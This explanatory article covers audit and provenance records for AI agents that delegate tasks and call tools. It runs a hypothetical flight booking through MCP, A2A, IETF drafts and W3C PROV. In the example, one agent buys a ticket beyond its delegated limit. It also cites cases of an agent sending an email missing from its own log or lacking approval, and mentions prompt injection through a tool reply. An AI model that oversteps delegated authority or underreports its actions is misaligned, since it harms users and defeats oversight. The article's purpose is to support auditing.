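# Provenance records for AI agents: delegation chains, tool calls, W3C PROV and C2PA

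## Agents, tool calls and delegation: what there is to record

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through other programs, for example by searching a database, sending a message or buying something. A tool call is one request from the agent to such a program, together with the reply. Agents also delegate work to other agents, sometimes ones run by another company, along with some authority to act. Someone surprised by the outcome may want a provenance record, which is a structured account of how a result or action came about, including the parties and inputs involved. When several companies take part, none can write the whole account alone, because each sees only the work that passed through its own systems.

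*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a mishap with a plane ticket that shows the difficulty. The document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards but has not adopted this draft. The version of the example below adds names and prices, and replaces the airline's agent with a plain booking tool.

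Ana asks her agent, which company A runs, for a refundable economy flight under 300 euros. A's agent delegates the job to an agent at a booking agency, B. B's agent calls a booking tool that an airline, C, operates. Ana receives a non-refundable business-class ticket for 1,140 euros, and she wants to know whose error it was.

### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a program that gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions. The model produces a structured call (the tool's name and the values to fill in), and the program executes the call and adds the reply to the model's input for the next step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define a tool call broadly, as any request made through a model that causes an outside system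 to read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. Looking up a fare and buying a ticket both count. This broad definition is useful for record-keeping because a wrong purchase may begin with a harmless-looking lookup that returned the wrong fare conditions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these calls. Anthropic offered it as an open standard to replace the custom connection that developers had to write for each new data source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

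In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent and holds the conversation. It opens a client for each connection to an outside server, and the server offers tools. In Ana's case, B's system is the host and C runs the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers calls, uses a weather lookup as an example. The request contains a number, the tool's name and the argument "New York". The reply contains the same number, a few lines of text about the weather and an error flag. A flight booking would look much the same, with a route, a date and a fare code as the arguments.

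The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made every request self-contained. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities and identity. In the protocol's example, the identity is a program name, "my-app", and a version number. None of these required fields contains the user's name, the reason for the request or a reference to an earlier call. To connect two calls, a server has to issue a label, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model has to send back with the next call.

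C's view is narrow by design. Under the Model Context Protocol's published architecture principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation, and the full history stays with the host. This protects users from tools that might read more than they need. It also keeps B's deliberations from the airline. Ana's own words are one step further away, with company A.

The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Because B's agent makes this call, any confirmation prompt would appear on a screen at the agency, not to Ana. C's tool can also ask for confirmation in the middle of a call by returning a request for input. B's client then repeats the call, under a new number, with the answer attached. In Model Context Protocol's sample, that answer consists of the word "accept" and some content, with no field for who accepted.

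### Handing work to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for the hand-over from A's agent to B's. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation now hosts both protocols.

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces A2A to four objects. An agent card is a public file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate to it. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed". Messages pass between the two sides while the work goes on, and an artifact is whatever the task produced, here the ticket. (A remote agent may also answer a simple request with a bare message, and then no task exists for anyone to refer to later.)

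The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a guiding principle that agents are opaque to each other, meaning that they cooperate on the basis of declared abilities and exchanged information, without sharing their plans or tools. A company can therefore offer an agent to strangers without exposing how it works. Ana's agent sees the task go from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and then receives a ticket. It does not see B's call to C or the fares that B's agent passed over. B's agent could have paused the task to ask for more input, which would have let a question about the price reach Ana, but the protocol leaves that decision to B's agent.

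Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The delegation chain is the series of hand-overs of authority from the principal to the agent that acts. Here, authority passes from Ana to A's agent, then from A's agent to B's. Each hand-over may narrow the authority but may not widen it, a rule engineers call attenuation. An agent with permission to spend 300 euros can pass on permission to spend 300, or 200, but not 1,140.

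Surapani and colleagues place the operator, the organisation that configures an agent and supplies its credentials, between the user and the agent in the delegation chain, because the operator's policy can forbid what the user asks for. Delegation can also be more complicated than in Ana's case. They point out that it need not form a simple line, since an agent can split a job among several others and their results can merge again.

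Ana's 300 euros may never have limited anyone's authority. If B buys through its own trade account, C's system checks that B is allowed to buy tickets, and B is allowed to buy any ticket on sale. The limit then exists only in Ana's prompt, and perhaps in a message between two agents, and no system enforces it.

### What each company's logs would show

When Ana complains, each company can look at its ordinary logs, and would find roughly the following.

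| Company | What its log would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| A (Ana's agent) | Ana's request, the message to B, changes in the task's state, the ticket that came back | Anything B's agent did between the message and the ticket |
| B (booking agency) | A's message, the agent's fare searches, the booking call to C, C's reply | Ana's own words, and whether A passed all of them on |
| C (airline) | A request from B's account for a particular fare, the payment, the ticket issued | Ana's conditions, and everything that A and B told each other |

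These entries have several possible explanations. A's agent may have shortened the request and dropped the word "refundable". B's agent may have received every condition, found nothing under 300 euros and booked what was available. C's tool may have described the fare misleadingly, or B's agent may have misread a correct description.

Pooling the logs would let someone follow Ana's three conditions from system to system and see where they vanished, which might be enough among companies that trust one another. But A's log might contain a message to B with all three conditions, while B's log contains a message from A with only the route and the date. Either company could have edited its copy, both have a motive, and Ana can't tell which one did. Matching the entries may also take guesswork, because the task identifier that A and B share is not a required field in B's call to C. Even an accurate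 log from C would not resolve the dispute, because it would show only that an agency with a valid account bought a ticket that was for sale.

Kühlewind and Birkholz see the same gap in payment systems, where a typical log entry shows that a payment went through but does not connect it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how authority passed to the payer. They think better logging by the agent alone would not close the gap. An agent that records itself can produce useful data, but its operator could still disown that data if an outsider presented it as evidence.

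### Logs, provenance, authentication and attribution

A log lists events, such as C's server receiving a booking request at 14:02 and issuing a ticket. Provenance describes how events and data are related. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which others can use to judge its quality or trustworthiness. The provenance of Ana's ticket would connect it to the booking call, the call to the task B's agent was working on, and the task to the request Ana typed. Logs might record all of these events without recording the connections between them.

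Within provenance, Surapani and colleagues distinguish between the path that authority takes, from user to agent to sub-agent, and the path that content takes, from documents and tool replies into the model's reasoning. C's booking tool lies on both paths. B's agent exercises authority when it calls the tool, and the tool's reply is text that the model reads and may act on. If the agent made the purchase because the fare description contained a misleading phrase, or an instruction that someone had planted there (an attack known as prompt injection), a record of authority alone would show nothing wrong and would omit the cause.

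Authentication establishes who is making a request. C authenticated B by checking the agency's credentials, but this check established nothing about Ana. Authorization is the separate decision of whether policy permits a particular action. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for the specific action it requests.

Ana wants attribution, a link from the purchase to the party responsible for it. Logs, provenance and authentication all help establish that link, but even together they are not enough. Suppose B's agent chose business class because A's message was ambiguous. A complete account would show exactly how the purchase came about, but not whether A should have written more clearly or B should have asked.

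### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

The quarrel over A's message to B is the easier part of Ana's problem, because cryptography has standard answers to it.

A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file or message of any size. Changing a single character of the input gives a different string, and for the procedures in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string. If A and B had exchanged hashes of the message when A sent it, neither could later substitute another version unnoticed.

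A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key that nobody else should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the message hasn't changed since. With A's signature on the message, B could prove what A's agent had asked for, but not that the agent had passed on Ana's wishes correctly.

A public key is only a number, so somebody has to vouch for whose it is. They do this with a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a named person, organisation or machine. Certificates usually come from companies or public bodies that specialise in issuing them. The relying party, who receives the message and must decide whether to trust it, needs a key that it accepts from the start, called its trust anchor.

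An access token is a credential that one server issues and another accepts as permission for particular actions. Its named fields, or token claims, can identify the issuer, the client, the permitted actions and when the permission expires. Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example of a token that lets an agent write to a calendar service until a set time. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, so a token in a log shows that someone had permission, but not always who.

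### Two existing standards

Unlike these devices, two existing standards specify what a record should contain, each for its own purpose. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a shared vocabulary for describing how a thing came about and who took part, so that different systems could exchange such descriptions. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to let people check where a media file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. Its format does this with a signed history of the file.

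Wee (2026) argues in *Trust by design* that tools for checking authenticity work well for static files but cannot by themselves establish what an autonomous system did and under whose authority. Ana's ticket, for example, is a genuine file that the airline issued, but she still does not know who chose business class.

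## What a record of a delegated action must contain

Ana's complaint illustrates most of what a record must contain: what she asked for, which agent bought the ticket and for whom, what the agent was allowed to buy at that moment, what information it had, exactly what it bought, and whether anyone approved the purchase.

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) give a similar list for offices where people and agents share work. An auditor should be able to find out who delegated a task and under which policy, which version of the agent did it, what the agent relied on, and who approved or changed the result.

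Each of these answers needs its own field. An ordinary log may contain the same facts in its text, but they are hard to find there. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents' actions and tests it on synthetic workloads. When plain text was searched for delegations, only about one hit in thirteen was correct. A query on a dedicated delegation field returned only correct hits.

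### Four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record. Each record contains an identifier, a time, a type, a trace identifier and a parent identifier. The trace identifier is the same for every record of one task, so an auditor can use it to collect them. The parent identifier points to the event that led to the recorded one, so the auditor can use it to put the records in order. The field names are still provisional.

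| Record | What it captures | Its own fields | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals, and conversations between agents | No sample yet | The user's side, which in practice means the application the user types into |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | Who acted and on whose behalf; target and operation; delegation chain; scope and expiry of the permission | The agent |
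| Delegation | A hand-over of authority | Who delegated to whom; scope; constraints such as an expiry time | The agent that delegates |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | Permissions before and after; what triggered the change; who was responsible | Any party involved in the change |

The draft is unclear about who writes action records. It assigns them to the agent but defines them as records made at the boundary where the action took effect, and that boundary belongs to the tool or service. Services are also supposed to write records, based on the request they received rather than the agent's report of it.

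It would be safest for the record to include both the agent's own log and the log of the system it acted through. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an agent's log contains three emails to outsiders, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. Nothing in the agent's log would reveal the fourth. They also prove more generally that if an agent's operator writes all the records and can leave actions out, the records look the same whether or not the agent broke a rule, so they can never confirm that it obeyed.

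The action record must contain the whole delegation chain, not just the last agent in it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires this, arguing that a record naming only the acting party is insufficient for agents. If the record of Ana's booking named only B's agent, it would leave out Ana and company A.

### Why authority needs a history

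An agent's permissions can change during a task, whereas in older systems they mostly changed at planned points. The agent may ask a person for more permissions, pass a narrower permission to another agent, or work past an expiry time. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat authorization as a state that changes over time. In their sample record, an agent that may only read a calendar gains permission to write to it after the user approves. An auditor can start from the first grant and apply each later change in order, up to the action in question.

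Suppose Ana raises her limit from 300 to 350 euros at 14:05. A 340-euro purchase would exceed the agent's authority at 14:02 but not at 14:06. If the record contained only the final limit, a purchase at 14:02 would also appear authorized. Surapani and colleagues recommend logging the state of the delegation chain at the time of each call, not just the final token. The problem grows with the length of the task, because an agent that orders supplies for weeks may act under many successive permissions.

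Timestamps alone can put an approval and a purchase in the wrong order if two companies' clocks differ by more than the time between the events. An action record is easier to check if it also identifies the specific grant the agent relied on, as Zhao and colleagues' sample records do.

### Ana's booking as six records

The table shows one possible version of events. All six records have the same trace identifier, trip-81.

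| Record | Parent | Time | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | none | 14:00:05 | A | Ana asks for a refundable economy flight under 300 euros |
| auth-1 | int-1 | 14:00:20 | A | Before: no permission to buy. After: one refundable economy ticket under 300 euros. Trigger: Ana's approval |
| del-1 | int-1 | 14:00:30 | A | From A's agent to B's agent. Scope: buy one ticket. Constraints: refundable, economy, under 300 euros, expires 15:00 |
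| int-2 | del-1 | 14:00:31 | A and B | Message from A's agent to B's agent, with all three conditions |
| act-1 | int-2 | 14:01:10 | B and C | Fare search. Reply: only non-refundable business seats left, 1,140 euros |
| act-2 | int-2 | 14:02:00 | B and C | Booking. Arguments: business, non-refundable, 1,140 euros. Result: ticket issued |

An auditor would start from the booking, act-2, and follow the parent links back through int-2 and del-1 to Ana's request. Her three conditions appear intact in every record before the booking. The first violation is in the arguments of act-2, which conflict with the constraints in del-1, so B's agent bought something it had no authority to buy. If int-2 had lacked the word "refundable", the error about refundability would have started with A.

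Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record has no field for arguments. In that form, act-2 would show that B's agent, acting for Ana, performed the operation "book flight" at airline C with permission to buy a ticket. The fields would all be accurate but wouldn't reveal a problem.

A second IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It describes how agents can use existing login and permission standards, and an IETF working group has since adopted it under a new name, AI Identity Management System. The draft sets a minimum of seven fields for an audit log. Zhao and colleagues point out that these fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email, and suggest adding those details.

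Bindschaedler and colleagues record the arguments both as the model proposed them and as the software executed them. If B's own software had replaced an economy fare code with a business one, only a record with both versions would show that the model had chosen correctly.

The parent link holds only one identifier, so it can't show that B's agent acted on both the message from A and the reply to its fare search. Bindschaedler and colleagues add a field that lists the documents and earlier tool replies behind an action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) limits such a list to text that entered the model's input. In Ana's case, the list would include the fare description the agent read but not the airline's whole price list.

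The record of an action's effects also needs more than a success message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes in it the action's value, whether it is reversible, what it changed, who the other party was and whether anyone has undone it. Ana would care most about whether B can still cancel the ticket.

### What counts as approval

Zhao and colleagues describe a case where a company requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and attachment of certain emails before an agent sends them. For one email, the person approved the right recipient and file, and the agent sent it three seconds later. The agent, the permission server and the mail gateway each recorded its part, and the three records agree.

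The only evidence of approval for a second email is a confirmation that the agent's own chat window logged under the user's account. The permission server has no matching grant. Zhao and colleagues count this as a violation if the server's log is complete. The AI Identity Management System draft supports this reading, because under its rules a confirmation in an agent's interface counts as an authorization only once the permission server has issued a grant for it.

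A third email also has no grant on record, but the company lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao and colleagues reach no verdict on this email because the grant may have existed.

An approval field should therefore identify the person, the time, the grant, and the exact arguments that the person approved. If Ana had tapped "yes" on a prompt that asked only whether to book the flight, the record should not suggest that she had accepted a price of 1,140 euros. (Even a perfect approval record can't show what the person understood.)

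People also change what an agent proposes, which a yes-or-no field cannot record. CHAP, which the company Brightbeam AI has published as a working draft with two implementations, has a separate record for these changes. It contains the agent's version, the edits, the final version, the reviewer and the reason. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a reviewer softens a reply to a customer and mentions a goodwill credit. An optional marker shows whether the reviewer improved the wording or changed the decision.

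### Full text or hashes

The messages and tool replies behind a purchase may contain passport numbers, health details or confidential prices. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore prefer to put only a hash of each tool reply in the action record and store the reply elsewhere. They want future specifications to allow the same for conversations. Shahid and colleagues also cite tool calls by hash where they can, instead of copying whole transcripts.

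*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its format, which Kühlewind and Birkholz name as the main candidate for recording interactions between users and agents, stores a session as a list of messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. It records tool arguments and replies verbatim. The paper compares eleven laws, standards and guidelines, and finds that all those specific to AI require a record of inputs and outputs.

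A hash can be used to check a surviving copy of a message but not to recover the text, so if the receiving agent keeps only the hash and the sending agent deletes the original, the user can't find out what the message said. A hash also does little to hide a short answer. Anyone can hash "refundable" and "non-refundable" and see which one matches, unless the writer added a secret random value before hashing.

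Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key, so an operator could decrypt three events out of a thousand for an auditor without revealing the rest. This preserves the text, but the auditor depends on the operator to cooperate and keep the files.

Much of this disagreement concerns free text. The fare class, price and refund terms are short, and an investigator needs to read them because Ana's case depends on comparing them across records. A hash would be enough for the rest of the conversation, provided someone is required to keep the original for a set period.

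### Which agent was it?

"B's agent" is an imprecise name because B may change the agent's model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any request). If B changes either on Tuesday, tests on Wednesday would reveal little about what the agent did on Monday.

Kühlewind and Birkholz identify the running program by an identifier within its operator's domain and a short-lived credential tied to a key that only the program holds. They would also like a label that distinguishes AI agents from ordinary services and from programs that a human operates. Ana could use these details to find out which company to complain to, but not which model or instructions produced the purchase.

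Birkholz and colleagues require a record to name the model and its provider. The name and version of the software around the model are optional, and the record can include changes to the system prompt as system events. These fields help explain the agent's behaviour, but the model's name doesn't identify the company responsible, because thousands of companies may use the same model.

In CHAP, an agent's name can include a version, as in "triage-bot#v3.2". This label is easy to read, but it's reliable only if the operator updates it when the agent changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use hashes of the agent's program, tool connections and add-on packages, which would reveal unannounced changes to them. An operator can hash its own software but not a model that another company hosts, so it has to rely on the provider's name for that model.

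Zhao and colleagues add safeguards, such as the approval step, to the list of what a record must contain. The record needs the versions of the model, the tool descriptions, and these safeguards to show that the agent in use is the one its operator documented.

A record needs both kinds of information covered by these proposals. The operator and the running instance identify who is accountable, while the model version, system prompt, tool set and controls describe what was running. The operator could keep the second group in a stored configuration file and put only the file's hash in each record.

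### How much detail

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes one record per task, with an entry for each stage and each handover. Bindschaedler and colleagues record every tool call, approval decision and delegation. In their tests, each recorded event added 512 bytes and a typical delay of 48 microseconds, so 100,000 events would take up about 51 megabytes. Birkholz and colleagues also include the model's written reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out.

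Small entries take few resources to store, but Surapani and colleagues think the links between them take the most resources to record and search at scale. More detailed records also expose more about users, including those who never complain.

It seems sensible to record at least every tool call and every hand-over. Recording only the actions that look important, such as the purchase, would leave out act-1, the fare search record, which alone shows what information B's agent had when it bought the ticket.

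*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving different readers different views of the same evidence. Users would see the steps with real consequences, developers would see errors and detailed histories, and auditors would see the versions of policies and models. A person affected by an action would see only that action, its stated basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

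### A common minimum

Three of these proposals can be compared question by question.

| Question | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Birkholz and colleagues | Shahid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was asked? | Interaction record | Message, usually in full | Task and its input |
| Who acted? | Running program | Model and provider | Named participant, with version |
| For whom? | Principal and whole chain | No dedicated field | Whoever delegated the task |
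| Under what authority? | Scope, expiry and history of changes | No dedicated field | Participant's permissions and policy references |
| On which inputs? | One parent event | Earlier messages and tool results | Citations, with hashes where available |
| With what effect? | Target and operation, but no arguments or result in the sample | Tool arguments and result | The finished work |
| Who approved it? | Approval and the permission change it triggered | Only as a message | Approver, edits and reason |

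The only fields all three proposals require are a label that groups related events, the type of each event, and some name for the agent. Even the time of an entry is optional in Birkholz and colleagues' format. The required fields would not settle Ana's complaint, so a useful minimum record has to combine the proposals, taking authority and delegation from the first, tool arguments and results from the second, and approvals and citations from the third. For the booking, that record would look like this.

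| Field | Value in act-2 |
|---|---|
| Record, task and time | act-2, trip-81, 14:02:00 |
| Writer of this record | Airline C |
| Agent | Operator B, running instance 7, hash of its configuration |
| Principal and delegation chain | Ana, A's agent, B's agent |
| Authority in force | del-1: one refundable economy ticket under 300 euros, until 15:00 |
| Inputs | int-2 and act-1, with hashes of their text |
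| Action and arguments | Book flight: business, non-refundable, 1,140 euros |
| Effect | Ticket issued, cannot be cancelled for a refund |
| Approval of these arguments | None |

The record needs a separate field for its writer because the same event can have two records. C would need B to supply the configuration, the chain and the authority, and C's copy should mark those fields as B's statements.

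"None" in the last row is also information, because an empty field could mean that nobody approved the purchase, that the software doesn't record approvals, or that someone lost the entry. Such a gap can prevent any verdict, as the third email in Zhao and colleagues' case shows. The record should therefore distinguish between "none", "not recorded" and "unknown".

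## W3C PROV: describing who acted for whom

A record of Ana's booking has to connect her request, a message, a fare list and a ticket to the people and programs responsible for them. PROV provides standard terms for such connections. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains vocabularies for describing data, W3C published PROV on 30 April 2013 as twelve documents, four of which became Recommendations (W3C's finished standards). The first defines the terms, and the second defines PROV-N, a notation for human readers. The third, PROV-O, expresses the same terms in RDF, the web's format for linked data. The fourth gives rules for checking records and drawing conclusions from them.

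The working group kept PROV independent of any particular field so that geneticists and journalists could both use it. PROV has no terms for prompts, language models or access tokens.

### Entities, activities and PROV agents

PROV sorts everything in a record into three types. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines an entity as a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. Ana's request, the fare list and the ticket are all entities. If a fixed aspect changes, the result is a new entity. In one of the paper's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge are two entities, and the drive uses the first and produces the second. Similarly, B's system prompt before and after an edit would be two entities.

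An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, such as a fare search.

A PROV agent is something that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for what another PROV agent does. The three common kinds in the standard are people, organisations and running software, so Ana, company A, both AI agents and the airline's booking tool can all be PROV agents. A PROV agent need not be autonomous, and Moreau and Missier's examples include a grammar checker.

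A PROV agent can also be an entity, so a record can include where the agent came from. B's agent could be recorded both as the software that made the booking and as an entity built from a particular model, prompt and set of tools.

Seven relations connect the three types.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | The booking used the fare list |
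| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | The booking produced the ticket |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity is a transformation or update of another, or builds on it | A's message came from Ana's request |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced, without saying what | The fare search informed the booking |
| wasAssociatedWith | A PROV agent had a role in an activity and some responsibility for it | B's agent made the booking |
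| wasAttributedTo | A PROV agent bears some responsibility for an entity | Ana wrote the request |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One PROV agent acted for another | B's agent acted for A's agent |

The relation names are in the past tense because PROV describes what happened. A permission concerns what may happen, so it does not fit easily into this vocabulary.

Derivation requires more than use. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used that paint, but nobody would normally say the finished picture derived from it. PROV lets whoever writes the record decide when one thing influenced another, which is difficult with a language model. If B's agent read forty fares before booking, its operator could truthfully write "used" for all forty, but might have no way of knowing which affected the choice.

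Attribution in PROV is also weaker than the attribution Ana wants. It means only that the PROV agent had a role in some activity that produced the entity, and several PROV agents may have had such a role.

### Acting on behalf of someone

The relation actedOnBehalfOf links a delegate, the PROV agent that acted, to the responsible party, the agent it acted for. It can also include the activity in which the delegate acted, an identifier and further attributes.

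Moreau and Missier define delegation as an assignment of authority and responsibility for a specific activity. The party that delegates "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, formalize this with an inference rule that if one PROV agent acted for another in an activity, both were associated with that activity. Recording that B's agent acted for A's agent in the booking therefore implies that A's agent had some responsibility for it.

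The standard does not specify how much of that responsibility each agent bears. In Moreau and Missier's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way.

The relation also covers cases where nobody granted any authority. The full definition allows a PROV agent to take on the assignment "by itself", and a mailing-list exchange between two of the standard's editors (Lebo, 2012) shows that the group wanted to include PROV agents that volunteer to represent another. A record could therefore show B's agent as acting for Ana even if she had never asked it to.

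Another member of the group had asked why the draft described chains of responsibility but not chains of authorization or supervision. Moreau (2011) replied that the exact relation depends on the field and should be specified with a type label. In the finished standard's example, a programmer acts for a researcher under "line-management" and the researcher acts for a funder under a "contract", but PROV defines neither label.

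An association can also name a plan, an entity representing the steps a PROV agent intended to take to reach a goal. A plan can have any form, such as a workflow file or a written instruction. Two PROV agents can have different plans for the same activity. This would suit a case where A's agent expected an economy ticket and B's agent planned to buy whatever was available.

Moreau and Missier suggest that software could compare a plan with what actually happened. The software would need its own rules for the comparison, because PROV doesn't prescribe how to write a plan. A plan also records what an agent intends to do rather than the limits on what it may do, so if B's agent had planned from the start to buy business class, the purchase would match its plan.

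### Ana's booking in PROV

In the version below, A's agent passes on all three of Ana's conditions. The activity "forward" represents A's agent writing the message to B's agent. A hyphen marks an optional value that the recorder left out, in this case the time. The prefix "ex:" marks attributes that are not part of PROV.

```
wasAttributedTo(request, ana)
used(forward, request, -)
wasGeneratedBy(message, forward, -)
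used(search, message, -)
wasGeneratedBy(fares, search, -)
activity(book, [ex:cabin="business", ex:refundable="no", ex:euros=1140])
used(book, message, -)
used(book, fares, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ticket, book, -)
wasAssociatedWith(book, agentB, message)
actedOnBehalfOf(agentB, agentA, book)
actedOnBehalfOf(agentA, ana, book)
```

The association names the message as the plan that B's agent was relying on.

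Ana might first ask what went into her ticket. A program would start at "ticket" and find that the activity "book" generated it, using the fare list and the message. The fare list came from the search, which also used the message. The message came from "forward", which used the request, and the request belongs to Ana.

This walk finds both inputs to the booking, unlike the parent links in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft. It also orders the events without relying on each company's server clock. An activity can only use something that already exists, so "forward" must have produced the message before the booking used it.

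She might also ask who was responsible for the purchase. The program starts at "book", finds that B's agent was associated with it, and follows the actedOnBehalfOf links to A's agent and then to Ana.

### Does following the links recover the delegation chain?

Surapani and colleagues write that a program can always recover the full delegation chain by following actedOnBehalfOf links one after another. In their account, actedOnBehalfOf corresponds exactly to the delegation chain, and the full chain is the transitive closure of the links, meaning everything the program can reach this way.

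A relation is transitive if it carries over from step to step, as "is taller than" does. Following links can be useful even when the relation isn't transitive. For example, "is a child of" links lead to a person's ancestors, even though a person's grandchild is not their child. "Owes money to" links don't work this way, because Ana doesn't owe Cleo money just because Ana owes Ben and Ben owes Cleo.

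Cheney and colleagues include rules that make two PROV relations transitive, both of which connect descriptions of the same thing. They state that wasDerivedFrom has no such rule, and they give a counterexample for wasInformedBy. In a version based on Ana's case, B's agent works on the task from 14:00 to 14:10 and completes the booking at 14:02, and Ana raises her limit at 14:05. Ana's change informed the task, and the task informed the booking, but the change can't have informed the booking because the booking was already over.

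The document contains no rule that makes actedOnBehalfOf transitive, and no remark that such a rule is missing. A program that applies only PROV's own rules therefore can't conclude from the record above that B's agent acted for Ana. A person may still draw that conclusion, but how safe it is depends on the activities that the links name.

**The links name the same activity** in Ana's record. Under the rule for delegation, all three parties were associated with the booking, and the order of the links gives the order of the hand-overs. PROV's designers had this use in mind. The programmer, researcher and funder in their example share one activity, and Missier (2012) recalled that the group first called the concept a "responsibility chain" and later dropped "chain". Surapani and colleagues' claim is reasonable in this case.

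**The links name different activities.** Suppose A's agent also works for another customer, Ben, and the record contains these three lines.

```
actedOnBehalfOf(agentB, agentA, book)
actedOnBehalfOf(agentA, ana, forward)
actedOnBehalfOf(agentA, ben, renewPassport)
```

A program that starts from B's agent and follows every link reaches both Ana and Ben, so it would list Ben as a principal for a flight he knows nothing about.

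Records from several companies will often look like this, because each company can describe only what it saw. Company A's log contains the message to B but not the booking, so A would most naturally name "forward" in its link to Ana. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) includes an example with the same feature. A chauffeur breaks a traffic rule and an officer stops the car. The link between the chauffeur and the celebrity in the car names a year of driving, not the traffic stop. Readers will assume that the stop happened during that driving, but no statement connects the two activities.

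The links omit the activity, and Cheney and colleagues treat each omitted activity as a separate unknown. Two such links would mean that B's agent acted for A's agent in some activity, and that A's agent acted for Ana in some activity. Later evidence might show that the two activities are the same, but a program must not assume so.

The activity is easy to omit in RDF because the plain form of actedOnBehalfOf connects two PROV agents and has no place for an activity. Including one requires a longer form, called a qualified delegation. Lebo and colleagues prefer the plain form when a recorder has no details to add. The working group itself left out an activity while drafting its introductory guide. Zednik (2012), in *delegation PROV-O example missing activity reference*, pointed out that one delegation included its activity in the PROV-N version but not in the RDF version.

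Delegation links that name the same activity can still exist for different reasons. B's agent acted for A's agent, which gave it the job, and for company B, which runs it. Both links could truthfully name the booking. A program following them would then return both Ana and the agency, and only type labels could show that one link concerns a customer's task and the other concerns running the software.

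A safer query would start from the activity and follow only links of the right type that name it. If the links name different activities, an auditor can look for a path through the data. In the example with Ben, the booking used a message that "forward" had produced, and A's agent was acting for Ana in "forward". No such path connects the booking to Ben's passport. This is good evidence about the case, although PROV has no rule that turns it into a delegation link.

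Alternatively, every company could name the same overall activity, such as trip-81, in its delegation links. PROV has no relation for one activity being part of another, so the companies would need to add their own to connect the booking to the trip, and they would have to share the identifier. Surapani and colleagues' claim therefore holds for records designed with this query in mind, but a record can follow every PROV rule and still give the wrong chain.

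### Scope and expiry

A delegation link has no standard field for what the delegate may do. A recorder could add an attribute such as "ex:limit=300", but PROV assigns no meaning to attributes from other vocabularies. A validator, a program that checks a record against PROV's rules, would therefore accept a record with a limit of 300 euros on the link and a price of 1,140 euros on the booking. It would also accept a later link with a limit of 2,000 euros, although this breaks the rule that a hand-over may not widen authority.

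Surapani and colleagues require much more than PROV captures. They want each delegation to specify the permitted operations, resources and recipients, a time window, a purpose, and how many times the authority may be passed on. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, has token fields for a delegation's purpose and constraints.

Passing a job on can require permission. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a type of delegation that may continue only for a fixed number of steps. Ana might have allowed A's agent to buy a ticket but not to involve another company. The PROV links would show that A's agent involved one, but not whether Ana had allowed it.

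Expiry looks easier, because PROV can record when an entity stops being valid. In Moreau and Missier's example, a "buy one beer, get one free" offer ends at 18:00, and Bob redeems it at 17:15. A recorder could likewise treat Ana's permission as an entity that the booking used and that expired at 15:00.

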